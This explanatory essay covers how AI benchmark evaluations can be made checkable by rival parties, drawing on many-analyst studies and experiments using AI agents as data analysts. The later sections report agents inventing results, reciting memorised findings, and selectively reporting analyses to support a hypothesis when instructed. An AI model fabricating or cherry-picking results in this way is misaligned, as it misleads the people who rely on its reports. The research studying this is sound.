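# Structuring AI capability evaluations so that hostile parties can replicate them

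## What it takes for an opponent to repeat an AI evaluation

An AI capability evaluation consists of a test meant to show what an AI model can do and the claim someone draws from the score. Most such tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or bugs in real software, with a rule for marking the answers. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and use some of them to decide whether a model is safe to release. Governments also run their own tests. Carro, Mester and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) that the European Union's AI Act builds benchmarks into several provisions.

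A hostile party is someone who wants to check an evaluation's result and either has a stake in the opposite conclusion or distrusts the evaluator. The term does not imply bad faith.

Even a friendly reader often cannot check an AI evaluation at present. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, began with two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which number to cite. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are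 "only beginning to emerge".

### Reproduction, robustness and replication

"Repeating" a study can mean several things. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) defines the terms used by the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that has run large projects to repeat studies. Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data. A robustness check means running other justifiable analyses on the same data. Replication means testing the same question on independent data. In the Center's own programme of checks on published research, successful reproduction did not by itself imply successful replication.

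The data in an AI evaluation are the records of what the model did. An opponent who has those records can reproduce the score, which mainly confirms that the arithmetic is right. The opponent can also test robustness by dropping tasks that look faulty or counting attempts another way. Replication requires running the model again. The weaker form reuses the old tasks, which guards against luck and careless bookkeeping but keeps any faults in the tasks. The stronger form uses new tasks of the same kind, which avoids those faults but invites argument about whether the new tasks really are of the same kind.

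### One test from start to finish

Imagine a company, Alder, that announces: "Our model can fix most security bugs without human help." Behind the sentence stands a test in which the model fixed 136 of 200 bugs, or 68%. A rival company, Birch, does not believe it. (Both companies are invented, and so is the test.)

Birch first has to know exactly what quantity Alder set out to estimate. Statisticians call this the estimand, and they define it separately from the method used to estimate it. For example, the share of these 200 bugs that the model fixes at the first attempt is a different estimand from the share of all security bugs in Python projects that it fixes in up to three attempts. Huang's *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) discusses two real agents that solved 79.2% and 78.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Those scores settle which agent solved more of the benchmark's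 500 problems, but the other agent might win if every software project counted equally. If Alder never states its estimand, Birch can run an honest test and get a different number without contradicting Alder's result.

Alder built its tasks from bugs in the public histories of Python projects. For each bug, it kept the report, the code before the repair, and the tests that the project's programmers wrote for the repair. Birch needs the full list of tasks, the benchmark's version, and the rule Alder used to choose tasks, including what it dropped. Omissions are common and often innocent. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on two of its models because of trouble with the computing set-up. Epoch AI itself uses 484, as its *SWE-bench Verified* page explains, so the same benchmark name covers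 at least three sets of problems. Birch can also dispute whether each task is fair. Alder can defend a task much more easily if it has a reference solution, which is a known repair that passes the tests. Anthropic advises in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many tries, the task is most likely broken.

A model's name alone does not identify what was tested, because companies that serve models over the internet can silently point an old name at a new version. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore want every score to carry the date of the run. For models that anyone may download and host, results can also depend on the host. Epoch AI found hosts that returned cut-off answers, and one that did not correctly receive the setting for how hard the model should reason, so all three levels performed alike. To repeat Alder's test, Birch needs to know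 the version, host, date and settings. Birch also needs access to the model, so it cannot repeat a test that Alder ran on an unreleased internal model, however complete the report.

Prompt wording is the easiest thing to publish and, on simple tests, probably the least worth disputing. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question science test. Each worded the prompt differently, and their default temperatures, which control randomness, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied both wording and temperature on one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on so few questions. Prompts matter more when the model works as an agent.

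Alder's model worked as an agent, so it needed a scaffold, the code that gives a model tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. Alder's scaffold let the model read and edit files and run commands. The harness is the software that feeds a benchmark's tasks to the model and scores the answers, though people use these terms loosely, and Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness". Any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together, and changing only the scaffold can move a coding score by more than ten points. Birch therefore needs the exact version of the scaffold's code. It also needs the computing environment, preferably with a digest, a fingerprint computed from the environment's contents, because an ordinary version tag can later point to different files. Evaluators also disagree about which kind of scaffold to use. A plain standard scaffold makes models comparable,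 while a polished commercial one comes closer to showing the most a model can do. Birch may suspect Alder of choosing whichever gave its model the higher score.

Alder also allowed two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt and three attempts per bug. It counted a bug as fixed if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@3. A stricter measure, pass^3, requires all three attempts to succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries at a task will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, but all three times only about 42% of the time. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Huang found that counting any success in four attempts, instead of the first attempt alone, raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. If Alder's model fixed 104 bugs at the first attempt, its score on first attempts would be 52%, which barely supports "most".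 Birch can work this out only if Alder kept a record of every attempt and how many tokens it used.

The two companies could argue longest over grading. Alder's harness runs the hidden tests and then asks an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, whether the repair is sound. Huang reports that on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent records graded by human experts, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first under the experts' grades, but OpenAI's GPT-4o came first when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge. One case doesn't prove favouritism, but Carro and colleagues recommend a judge from outside the tested model's family because of this risk. Code that checks answers can also misgrade them. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, and failed the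 test as written. Birch needs the grader's version, the judge's instructions and verdicts, and a sample that humans have also graded.

If the 200 bugs are a random sample from some larger stock of bugs, the 68% score has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. Suppose Birch's own model scored 64%. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference is 4 points, give or take 9, so Alder cannot claim a lead. Comparing the models bug by bug would usually narrow the margin. Public rankings have the same weakness. Huang judged 39 of the 45 possible pairings among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified too close to call, under a rule that also required a gap of at least two points. A margin of error also means little until Alder states whether it applies to performance on one fixed list of tasks or to expected performance on tasks of that kind. NIST, the US standards institute,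 calls the second quantity generalized accuracy and estimates it with explicit statistical models.

Finally, the headline claim should match what the evaluation measured. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) treats a benchmark result as an observation that a model, an instrument and a protocol produce together at a particular date, not as an intrinsic property of the model. On that view, Alder's results support a claim like "with this scaffold and budget, and three attempts, our model fixed 68% of 200 publicly known Python bugs". Alder instead announced a general ability to fix security bugs, so Birch could accept every number in the report and still reject the announcement.

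Published papers report only part of what Birch would ask for. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they disclosed their runs. Four papers on older question-and-answer or short coding tests averaged 0.66, and eight on agent tests averaged 0.38. None of the eight reported what the runs cost or gave a digest for the environment. One person did the scoring in a single pass, so the averages are rough, but checking whether a paper includes a cost figure or a digest takes little judgement. Incomplete records also make it harder to find out why a system failed. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), two agent systems both failed on 28 prompts, and the records were not detailed enough to tell whether the tasks were hard, the models shared a weakness, or something the tasks required was missing.

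### Opponents who suspect opposite errors

A rival company like Birch and the critic who thinks that AI companies exaggerate both suspect that Alder's score is too high. They will look for tests that are too easy and for contamination, meaning test material that has leaked into a model's training data and inflates its score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026, describes one search for contamination. OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to draw remembered answers out of three others: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could recite details of some problems or their official fixes, and the finding about its rivals' models is easier to believe because OpenAI reported the same problem in its own.

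Other critics think that tests understate what models can do, and that the public will learn of a dangerous ability too late. They worry about elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. A tester who makes one low-effort attempt can therefore truthfully report that a model failed at a task, even if it could succeed with better elicitation.

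Rival governments may suspect that an evaluation understated a model's capabilities or overstated them, depending on whose model was tested. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it put the model about eight months behind the frontier. A Chinese official has an obvious reason to ask whether the American testers worked as hard to elicit its capabilities as they would have for an American model. If a Chinese institute had reported that the model led the world, US officials would ask whether the test questions had leaked. Companies' suspicions shift in the same way when a competitor tests their model.

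Addressing one critic's suspicion can strengthen the other's. If Alder spends weeks improving its prompts to satisfy the critic who fears underestimation, but tunes them on the same bugs it reports, it inflates the score and Birch has a fair complaint. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, proposes a solution in its *Best Practice* document (2026). Evaluators set aside a handful of items for exploration, tune on 70 to 80% of the items, and report results only on the remaining 20 to 30%, which nobody has looked at during tuning. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. This method answers both critics, but it makes the result of a small test much less precise. Alder would have about 50 bugs left for its final score, and the margin of error around 68% would double to about 13 points.

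Critics who say a test understates models' abilities and critics who say it overstates them can both be right. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. In July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some hidden tests rejected correct repairs, which makes models look weaker than they are, and others accepted incomplete repairs, which makes them look stronger. Of 731 tasks, a review by AI agents with a human making the final call found 200 broken, while a panel of software engineers found 249.

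### A correct result and an accepted one

OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. For about five months, SWE-Bench Pro had been an accepted test with OpenAI's endorsement, even though nearly a third of it was faulty.

The reverse can also happen, as the same episode shows. OpenAI had a motive for finding fault. *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, published by The Decoder, reports that OpenAI's coding agent had scored just 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on other tests. When the firm replaced the benchmark, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and passed one of Anthropic's. A competitor who knew only this could reasonably dismiss the audit, even if every finding in it was correct. That competitor should hesitate, though, because Artificial Analysis, which has no competing model,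 had dropped the test in mid-June, weeks before OpenAI published. It had found a separate fault, which was that some models had copied the official repair out of a project's stored history.

Whether a result is correct therefore depends on the model and the test, while whether opponents accept it depends on what they can see and whom they trust. The Center for Open Science similarly warns that "credible" and "trustworthy" are not synonyms of "true". Good method helps with both correctness and acceptance, but some measures help with only one. Alder and Birch could agree on a bland test that embarrasses neither of them and measures very little. Or Alder could write excellent new tasks, keep them secret and report an accurate score that Birch cannot verify.

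Alder would have a good reason to keep the tests private. Publishing a test lets anyone check it, but also lets developers train on it, either deliberately or by scraping it along with the rest of the internet. OpenAI's audits depended on open tasks. Engineers could read the tests and see, for instance, that one required a function name the problem description never mentioned. But because the tasks were public, the answers could also have ended up in the models' training data. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to limit contamination. It also suggests keeping full logs so that third parties can verify conclusions, but those logs contain the questions.

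Alder could publish its tasks and logs after the run and then retire the test. Birch could reproduce the 68% and rerun the same model for as long as Alder keeps it available, but Birch would have to write new bugs to test any later model. Alder could instead keep a held-out test set, whose items stay secret so that no developer can train on them. Birch could check it through an intermediary or by cryptographic means, but would then have to trust the checking scheme.

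## Many research teams, one dataset: how far conclusions move

Even if Alder publishes everything, including its tasks and the record of every attempt, the two companies may still disagree about what the data show. Social scientists have measured how often this happens in their own fields through many-analyst studies, in which organisers give independent teams the same dataset and question and compare their answers. Most of the analysts had little to gain from a particular answer, so their disagreements indicate how far two opponents could differ without either acting unfairly.

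### Red cards, brain scans and futures trades

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues published the first such study in 2018. They asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards, which send a player off, to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams used records of 2,034 players and the 3,147 referees those players had met in their careers. The median odds ratio was 1.31, where 1 means no difference, so a typical team put the odds of a red card 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. Estimates ranged from 0.9 to 2.9. Most were near the median, and the highest came from two outliers. However, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) note in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* that no two teams used the same statistical model.

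In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had 70 teams analyze the same set of brain scans and give yes-or-no verdicts on nine hypotheses about which regions become active when people gamble. No two teams processed the scans in the same way, and the verdicts varied considerably, even among teams whose maps of brain activity had looked much alike partway through the analysis. The yes-or-no format probably added to the disagreement, because two regions with nearly the same measured activity get opposite verdicts if they fall on either side of a statistical threshold. Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, left this study out of their comparison of many-analyst studies because its main results were verdicts without effect sizes. They found only three papers in the social sciences with results they could compare.

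In finance, Menkveld, Schertler, Theissen and colleagues (2021) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about a futures market. The data covered 17 years and 720 million trades, according to *Science as Done by Humans*, CXO Advisory's summary for investors. Menkveld and colleagues called the spread among the teams the non-standard error. It measures how much an estimate moves when a different team analyses the same sample, whereas the standard error measures how much it would typically move with a different random sample. The two were about equally large in their data, though CXO Advisory gives the non-standard error as 1.6 times the standard error for the hypothesis about the trend in market efficiency.

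The spread of results fell significantly after the teams received feedback from peer reviewers. The reviewers may have caught mistakes, or the teams may have moved towards what reviewers expected to see, and we can't tell which from the smaller spread alone. The participants also underestimated how much their results would differ. An opponent who gets an unexpected number may therefore suspect dishonesty when the difference is only ordinary variation.

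Suppose a benchmark score has a standard error of 2 points, and competent teams scoring the same logs would produce figures with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is the non-standard error. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add (2² + 3² = 13), so the combined error is √13, or about 3.6 points. The usual 95% margin grows from about 4 points either way to about 7. Using four times as many tasks would halve the standard error to 1 point but reduce the combined error only to about 3.2, because the teams would still disagree as much as before.

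### A hundred published claims

The organisers of these studies chose their own topics, and may have chosen ones on which analysts were bound to differ. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) started instead from a random sample of articles that 62 journals had published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to criminology. From these they took 100 studies with usable data and a claim that matched a single statistical test. At least five analysts received the article and data for each claim, and 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses in total. Each analyst worked alone, and none reanalysed their own study.

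The analysts first tested the claim by whatever methods they thought best and drew one conclusion. They then produced a single estimate to compare with the original. For this second task, the organisers sometimes told them which data to use or which cases to exclude, so that everyone would estimate roughly the same thing, but the analysts still chose their own statistical methods.

On the first task, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Analysts who rejected a published claim therefore nearly always did so because they thought the evidence was too weak.

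The estimates varied much more than the conclusions. Aczel and colleagues converted the estimates to Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, a d of 0.05 is half a point and a d of 0.20 is two points. Of 396 estimates, 34% were within 0.05 of the original and 57% were within 0.20. Every analyst's estimate was within 0.05 of the original in only 5 of 95 studies.

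All analysts agreed with the original conclusion on 34 of the 100 claims (the match with the 34% of estimates is a coincidence), and a majority agreed on 80. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, five analysts would be unanimous on only about 22 claims in 100. So the disagreements were concentrated in some claims, while others held up under almost any analysis a competent person would try. An opponent who reanalyzes a claim only once can't tell which kind it is.

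The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects. With extreme values excluded, the average d was 0.73 in the original studies and 0.49 in the reanalyses. The original authors may have leaned towards large effects or the reanalysts towards small ones, and Aczel and colleagues don't decide between these explanations. They expect that preregistration would remove this bias but do little to reduce the spread, because a preregistered plan is still only one of many possible plans.

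Experiments, in which researchers set the conditions themselves, held up better than observational studies, which rely on data such as surveys and official records. Aczel and colleagues found that 44% of estimates for experiments were within 0.05 of the original, compared with 28% for observational studies. Analysts were unanimous on nearly half of the experimental claims and on fewer than a third of the observational ones. This is probably because experiments have fewer variables to adjust for, so analysts have fewer adjustments to disagree about. The academic field mattered less, with the share of estimates within 0.05 ranging from 29% to 39% across economics, political science and psychology. Studies with large samples were no more robust than those with small ones, which fits the arithmetic of the non-standard error.

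These figures could be too optimistic, because the project left out studies whose original results had failed to reproduce, and its analysts had the original article, which may have pulled their choices towards it. They could also be too pessimistic, because some analysts may have wanted to find something new, and others may have made errors that the peer evaluators missed, since the evaluators judged written descriptions of the analyses and did not check the code.

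### Analysts' politics in the immigration project

Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams the same survey data from many countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. Of the 161 researchers, 83% had taught courses in data analysis. The teams' results ranged from large negative to large positive effects. Breznau and colleagues recorded the teams' design choices in detail, but those choices explained very little of the variation.

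People hold strong views on immigration, which makes this project the closest of the group to a dispute between hostile parties. Before the analysis began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) compared those answers with the results of 1,253 statistical models from 71 teams. Of the models from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% showed a statistically significant negative effect of immigration on support for social programmes, against 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams. The average effects were close, at −0.019 and 0.014 respectively. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, the gap widened from 0.033 to 0.085.

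They traced most of that gap, 68% by one calculation and 54% by another, to combinations of five design decisions. These included whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net migration, and whether to use every available country. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results on average, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive.

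The original study concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau say it missed the effect because its main analysis compared teams while holding their design choices fixed. In the same way, someone who compared only drivers travelling at the same speed would conclude that impatient drivers arrive no earlier than patient ones.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers and then disputed them. They argue that Borjas and Breznau's coding of academic disciplines effectively removed four teams whose 80 results contradicted the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. They also object that the link appears only after adjusting for disciplines, and that Borjas and Breznau give no good reason why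 it should. The newsletter article *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a significant effect in three.

Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the comment requires them to change their conclusions. In their original article's robustness check, ideology had a significant effect in 88% of 883 models, at a lenient 10% threshold. Borjas and Breznau report an effect in most of their models, while Auspurg and Brüderl report one in almost none of theirs, largely because they disagree about which models to count.

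The evidence for a political effect looks weak. The unadjusted difference in averages is small, the larger one depends on a contested adjustment, and only nine of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge the small number of anti-immigration teams and describe their evidence as exploratory. But no policy decision depended on the analysts' answers, and the analysts had no publication of their own to gain from them, so a weak effect among them would be a poor reason to assume that a company is unbiased about its own model.

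### Vague questions and unequal skill

Some critics blame much of the spread on the organisers' ambiguous questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the immigration project tested several hypotheses under one name. It offered two measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, from pensions to housing, which already makes twelve possible pairings. Two teams can get different answers and both be right if one relates yearly migration to support for public housing and the other relates the foreign-born population to support for pensions.

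Auspurg and Brüderl have made this objection most forcefully. They discuss the many-analyst method in general in *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science by many-analyst studies* (2024), which they wrote after reanalysing the red-card data. By their reading of the teams' reports, the 29 teams pursued at least four different questions. Some wanted to know the raw difference in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Most wanted to know whether referees treat players differently because of their skin colour, which requires adjusting for factors such as position, since defenders get more red cards. A few looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and others tried unusual methods to see what they would find.

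Auspurg and Brüderl then fixed the question as one about discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis, which covers every defensible combination of analysis choices, 486 in all. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation fell from 0.45 to 0.06. One could object that two people decided what counted as defensible. The results of the ten original teams that had clearly asked about discrimination partly answer this objection, because their standard deviation was 0.10.

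That is good evidence that vagueness caused much of the spread in the red-card study. It is weaker evidence that a clear question will usually produce agreement, because the 486 models mostly varied which player characteristics to adjust for. They all used the same outcome and the same sample of players, and those may be the choices that matter most. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, report that in four political-science cases, results shifted far more when they changed the outcome measure or the sample than when they changed the adjustments. The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* describes their finding that the same variable often had a significant positive effect in many models and a significant negative one in many others. Ganslmeier and Vlandas add that scholars disagree about which models are justified, so restricting the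 analysis to justified models may assume away the uncertainty under study.

Agreement among models also doesn't make their answer correct. All 486 models showed more red cards for darker-skinned players, but Auspurg and Brüderl think it fairly likely that the apparent discrimination would vanish with better data, because the records lacked the minutes each player played. Even a weak link between playing time, skin tone and red cards could account for the result.

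Huntington-Klein, Portner and colleagues tested the objection directly in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025). They had 146 teams estimate how DACA, a US programme for immigrants who had arrived as children, affected the chance that eligible people worked full time (the World Bank's *Same data, same research design* describes the task). Each team did the task three times. In the first round the teams had few constraints, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. In the second, the organisers gave every team the same research design, and the span rose to 4.0 points, largely because many teams did not follow the design exactly. In the third, the organisers also gave them cleaned data, and the span fell to 2.4 points.

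This question was much more specific than the red-card question, and about three-quarters of the initial spread remained even when the teams shared a design and a cleaned dataset. The project by Aczel and colleagues is less decisive on this point, because its organisers deliberately worded the claims in conceptual terms and say they could not isolate the effect of ambiguity. Vagueness seems to explain much of the spread when the question is vague, as in the red-card study, and considerably less when the organisers have already made it specific.

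Differences in analysts' skill explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. In Aczel and colleagues' project, analysts who rated their statistical expertise higher departed from the original estimates about as often as the rest, though few rated themselves low. Reanalyses that peer evaluators rated as medium quality supported the original conclusions slightly more often than those rated as high quality. Analysts who already knew the original study disagreed with its conclusion in 17% of cases, compared with 26% overall, but the 17% represents about seven reanalyses.

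In the 2021 version of the finance study, Menkveld and colleagues reported that the spread depended only weakly on a team's merits, the reproducibility of its work or its peer ratings. The published version, *Nonstandard errors* (2024), reports a smaller spread among more reproducible and more highly rated work. Recruiting stronger analysts might therefore narrow the differences somewhat, but none of these projects gives reason to think it would remove them.

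### What carries over to AI evaluations

In all of these studies, the organisers supplied the data. An AI evaluator produces the data by choosing tasks, a scaffold, a token budget and a number of attempts, and then running the model. These studies therefore correspond only to the last step of an AI evaluation, analysing the existing logs. If Birch reruns Alder's test with its own set-up, any differences caused by the set-up add to those caused by the analysis.

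That last step probably leaves less room for disagreement than a study of immigration does, because a benchmark score is usually just the share of tasks solved. AI evaluations also resemble experiments, since the evaluator controls the conditions. But anyone who analyses Alder's logs must still decide how to treat faulty tasks and runs that crashed or ran out of time. Alder's scores of 68% with three attempts and 52% with one also measure different things, much as the red-card teams answered different questions.

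AI evaluators can test a disputed choice by generating new data, which the researchers in the immigration and football studies could not do. If Alder and Birch disagree about the token budget, either can run the model with both budgets and measure the difference.

The DACA study suggests that a written protocol won't be enough to make two testers' results agree. Teams that received only a shared design interpreted or followed it differently, and the spread in their results narrowed only when they also received the same cleaned data. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be for Alder to share the code that runs and scores the test and a file listing which runs it counted and why. If Birch still gets a different score, the two companies have far fewer possible causes to argue about.

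Even if a hundred teams analysed the same logs and agreed on a score, contamination could have made that score far too high.

Two testers deciding whether a model is safe to release can reach opposite verdicts from nearly identical results, as teams did in the brain-scan study. If the limit for a dangerous ability is a score of 50%, one tester might measure 49% and pass the model while another measures 51% and fails it. Outsiders can recognise this only if both testers publish their scores and margins of error along with their verdicts.

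Borjas and Breznau had no record of the models each team had tried and discarded, so they could not tell how the teams arrived at their preferred ones. AI evaluators can have their software log every run. If Alder releases the complete log, including runs with set-ups it later abandoned, Birch can check whether 68% was the first result or the best of twenty.

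## AI agents as analysts: experiments that vary the analyst on purpose

Borjas and Breznau could not assign political views to their analysts, whose teams also differed in discipline and experience. With AI agents, a researcher can give one model the same data and question hundreds of times, change one paragraph of its instructions, and attribute any systematic difference in the results to that paragraph. The researcher can also keep the instructions and change the model, and can check the logs to see which analyses an agent tried and dropped.

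### Five outlooks, three datasets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran almost 5,000 sessions in which an agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact estimand, and worked alone for up to an hour with tools for writing and running code. The agent decided how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, then reported an estimate and a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis. One dataset was the football records. Another came from a randomised trial by METR, a research group that tests AI models, and agents used it to test whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third consisted of US election surveys, which agents used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology.

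Four models did the analyses, each under five personas, or outlooks written into the instructions. One was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false, and one expected it to be true. The other two instructed the agent to search for the most supportive analysis it could defend, and the harsher of these added "I DONT CARE HOW".

In early trials some agents had invented results, and others had recited the published football findings from memory. Bertran and colleagues therefore had an AI auditor read the full record of every session, including the code and its output. The auditor rejected a third of the 4,946 runs. It rejected 21 to 23% of runs for the three personas that were not instructed to search, and 53% and 57% for the two that were. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. Its own runs were rejected least often, at 18%, which may be because it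 did better work or because it judged its own work leniently.

The runs that passed all had the same estimand but still disagreed. On the TV-news question, some estimates were positive and others negative. On every dataset, the most eager persona supported the hypothesis far more often than the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on TV news and 66 on the METR trial. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. The choice of model mattered too, especially for the football data and the METR trial. Expecting a hypothesis to be true or false made only a modest difference by itself, so most of the shift came from the instruction to search.

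### Belief without instructions to cheat

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents' beliefs more opportunity to affect the results. The agents studied how immigration affects support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether a ratio of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing personas, based on real positions in the literature, and told both to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with access to its earlier results, and then chose one of the hundred models as its headline finding. With 20 agents per persona, this produced 160 reports.

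Opposing personas reached different results on all four questions. On immigration, the two camps' average estimates were 0.020 apart, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams. Miao and colleagues calculated the human gap by sorting 42 of the teams by how strongly they had believed the hypothesis beforehand, whereas Borjas and Breznau had sorted them by their views on immigration law. Researchers still dispute whether politics affected the human results at all. The evidence about the agents doesn't depend on the human comparison. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link with attitudes to welfare, the two personas still produced a gap of 0.008.

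The logs show that the gap arose after the first round, in which the opposing agents got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as each agent decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a headline result. Two agents, for instance, saw essentially the same negative estimate and responded in ways that would each look reasonable in a published paper. The anti-immigration agent took the estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and adjusted for them.

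An OpenAI model reviewed the 160 analyses after another agent had repaired statistical errors, and it passed 137 (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of them, three people to each analysis, and a majority passed 31 (78%). These rates are weak evidence that the analyses were sound. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer matched the human majority on only 28 of the 40, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing everything. The reviewers also saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, so they could not tell that an agent had picked it from a hundred.

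Better reviewers might not solve this. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, and an analyst who reports one result and leaves out 99 is also omitting information.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result from the same immigration data. They told agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and the average estimates barely changed. Differences in design may explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues wrote longer personas, reminded the agents of their perspective in every round, and made each agent single out one result. Alizadeh and colleagues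 stated the belief in one sentence and averaged over all the models that an agent reported. This contrast, along with the modest effect of expectations in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, suggests that a belief matters most when the agent also has to choose among many results.

Alizadeh and colleagues also explicitly told the agents to select results that fit the hypothesis. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates hardly changed, so an opponent who checked only those would have found almost nothing wrong. Only two of its conclusions quoted a decision rule from its own plan, such as requiring significant results on four of six outcomes, compared with half without the instruction. OpenAI's agent, Codex, declared the hypothesis supported in 5 runs, up from 3.

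### The m-value

Because a report can't reveal the analyses its author discarded, Miao and colleagues propose comparing its result with the results that other analyses would have given. Their measure is the m-value, with m for "multiverse". It starts from one fixed dataset and a large set of analyses that have passed review, each of which gives a result T. For a reported result t, one finds the share of analyses with results at or below t and the share with results at or above t, takes the smaller share, and doubles it:

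m = 2 × min(share with T ≤ t, share with T ≥ t)

Suppose 1,000 acceptable analyses of Alder's logs exist, and 20 of them give a score as high as Alder's or higher. The smaller share is 2%, which is doubled to give an m-value of 0.04. A result in the middle of the set would have an m-value near 1. Doubling treats unusually high and unusually low results alike, as in a two-sided p-value. But a p-value measures how surprising a result would be across new samples of data if the analysis were fixed and there were no real effect, while the m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis.

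For the immigration question, 60 agents with pro, anti and neutral personas produced about 6,000 analyses for roughly $100, and 4,392 passed review. Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams, using each estimate divided by its standard error. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, meaning they fell in the outermost 5% of the agents' range. If the human analyses had been random draws from the agents' set, only 5% would have fallen there. Among statistically significant human results, 40% were that extreme, against 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

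This is consistent with substantial selective reporting, as Miao and colleagues say, but people and agents may also analyse data differently. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never used. The agents' analyses had also gone through a repair and review process that the human ones had not. A team that underestimated its standard error would land in the tail without having selected its results. The choice of AI company seems to matter less, since a second set of analyses, from OpenAI's agent, agreed on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 threshold.

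A claim with a small m-value can still be right. If only one analyst notices that a group of tasks is faulty, that analyst's corrected score may be far from everyone else's and yet correct.

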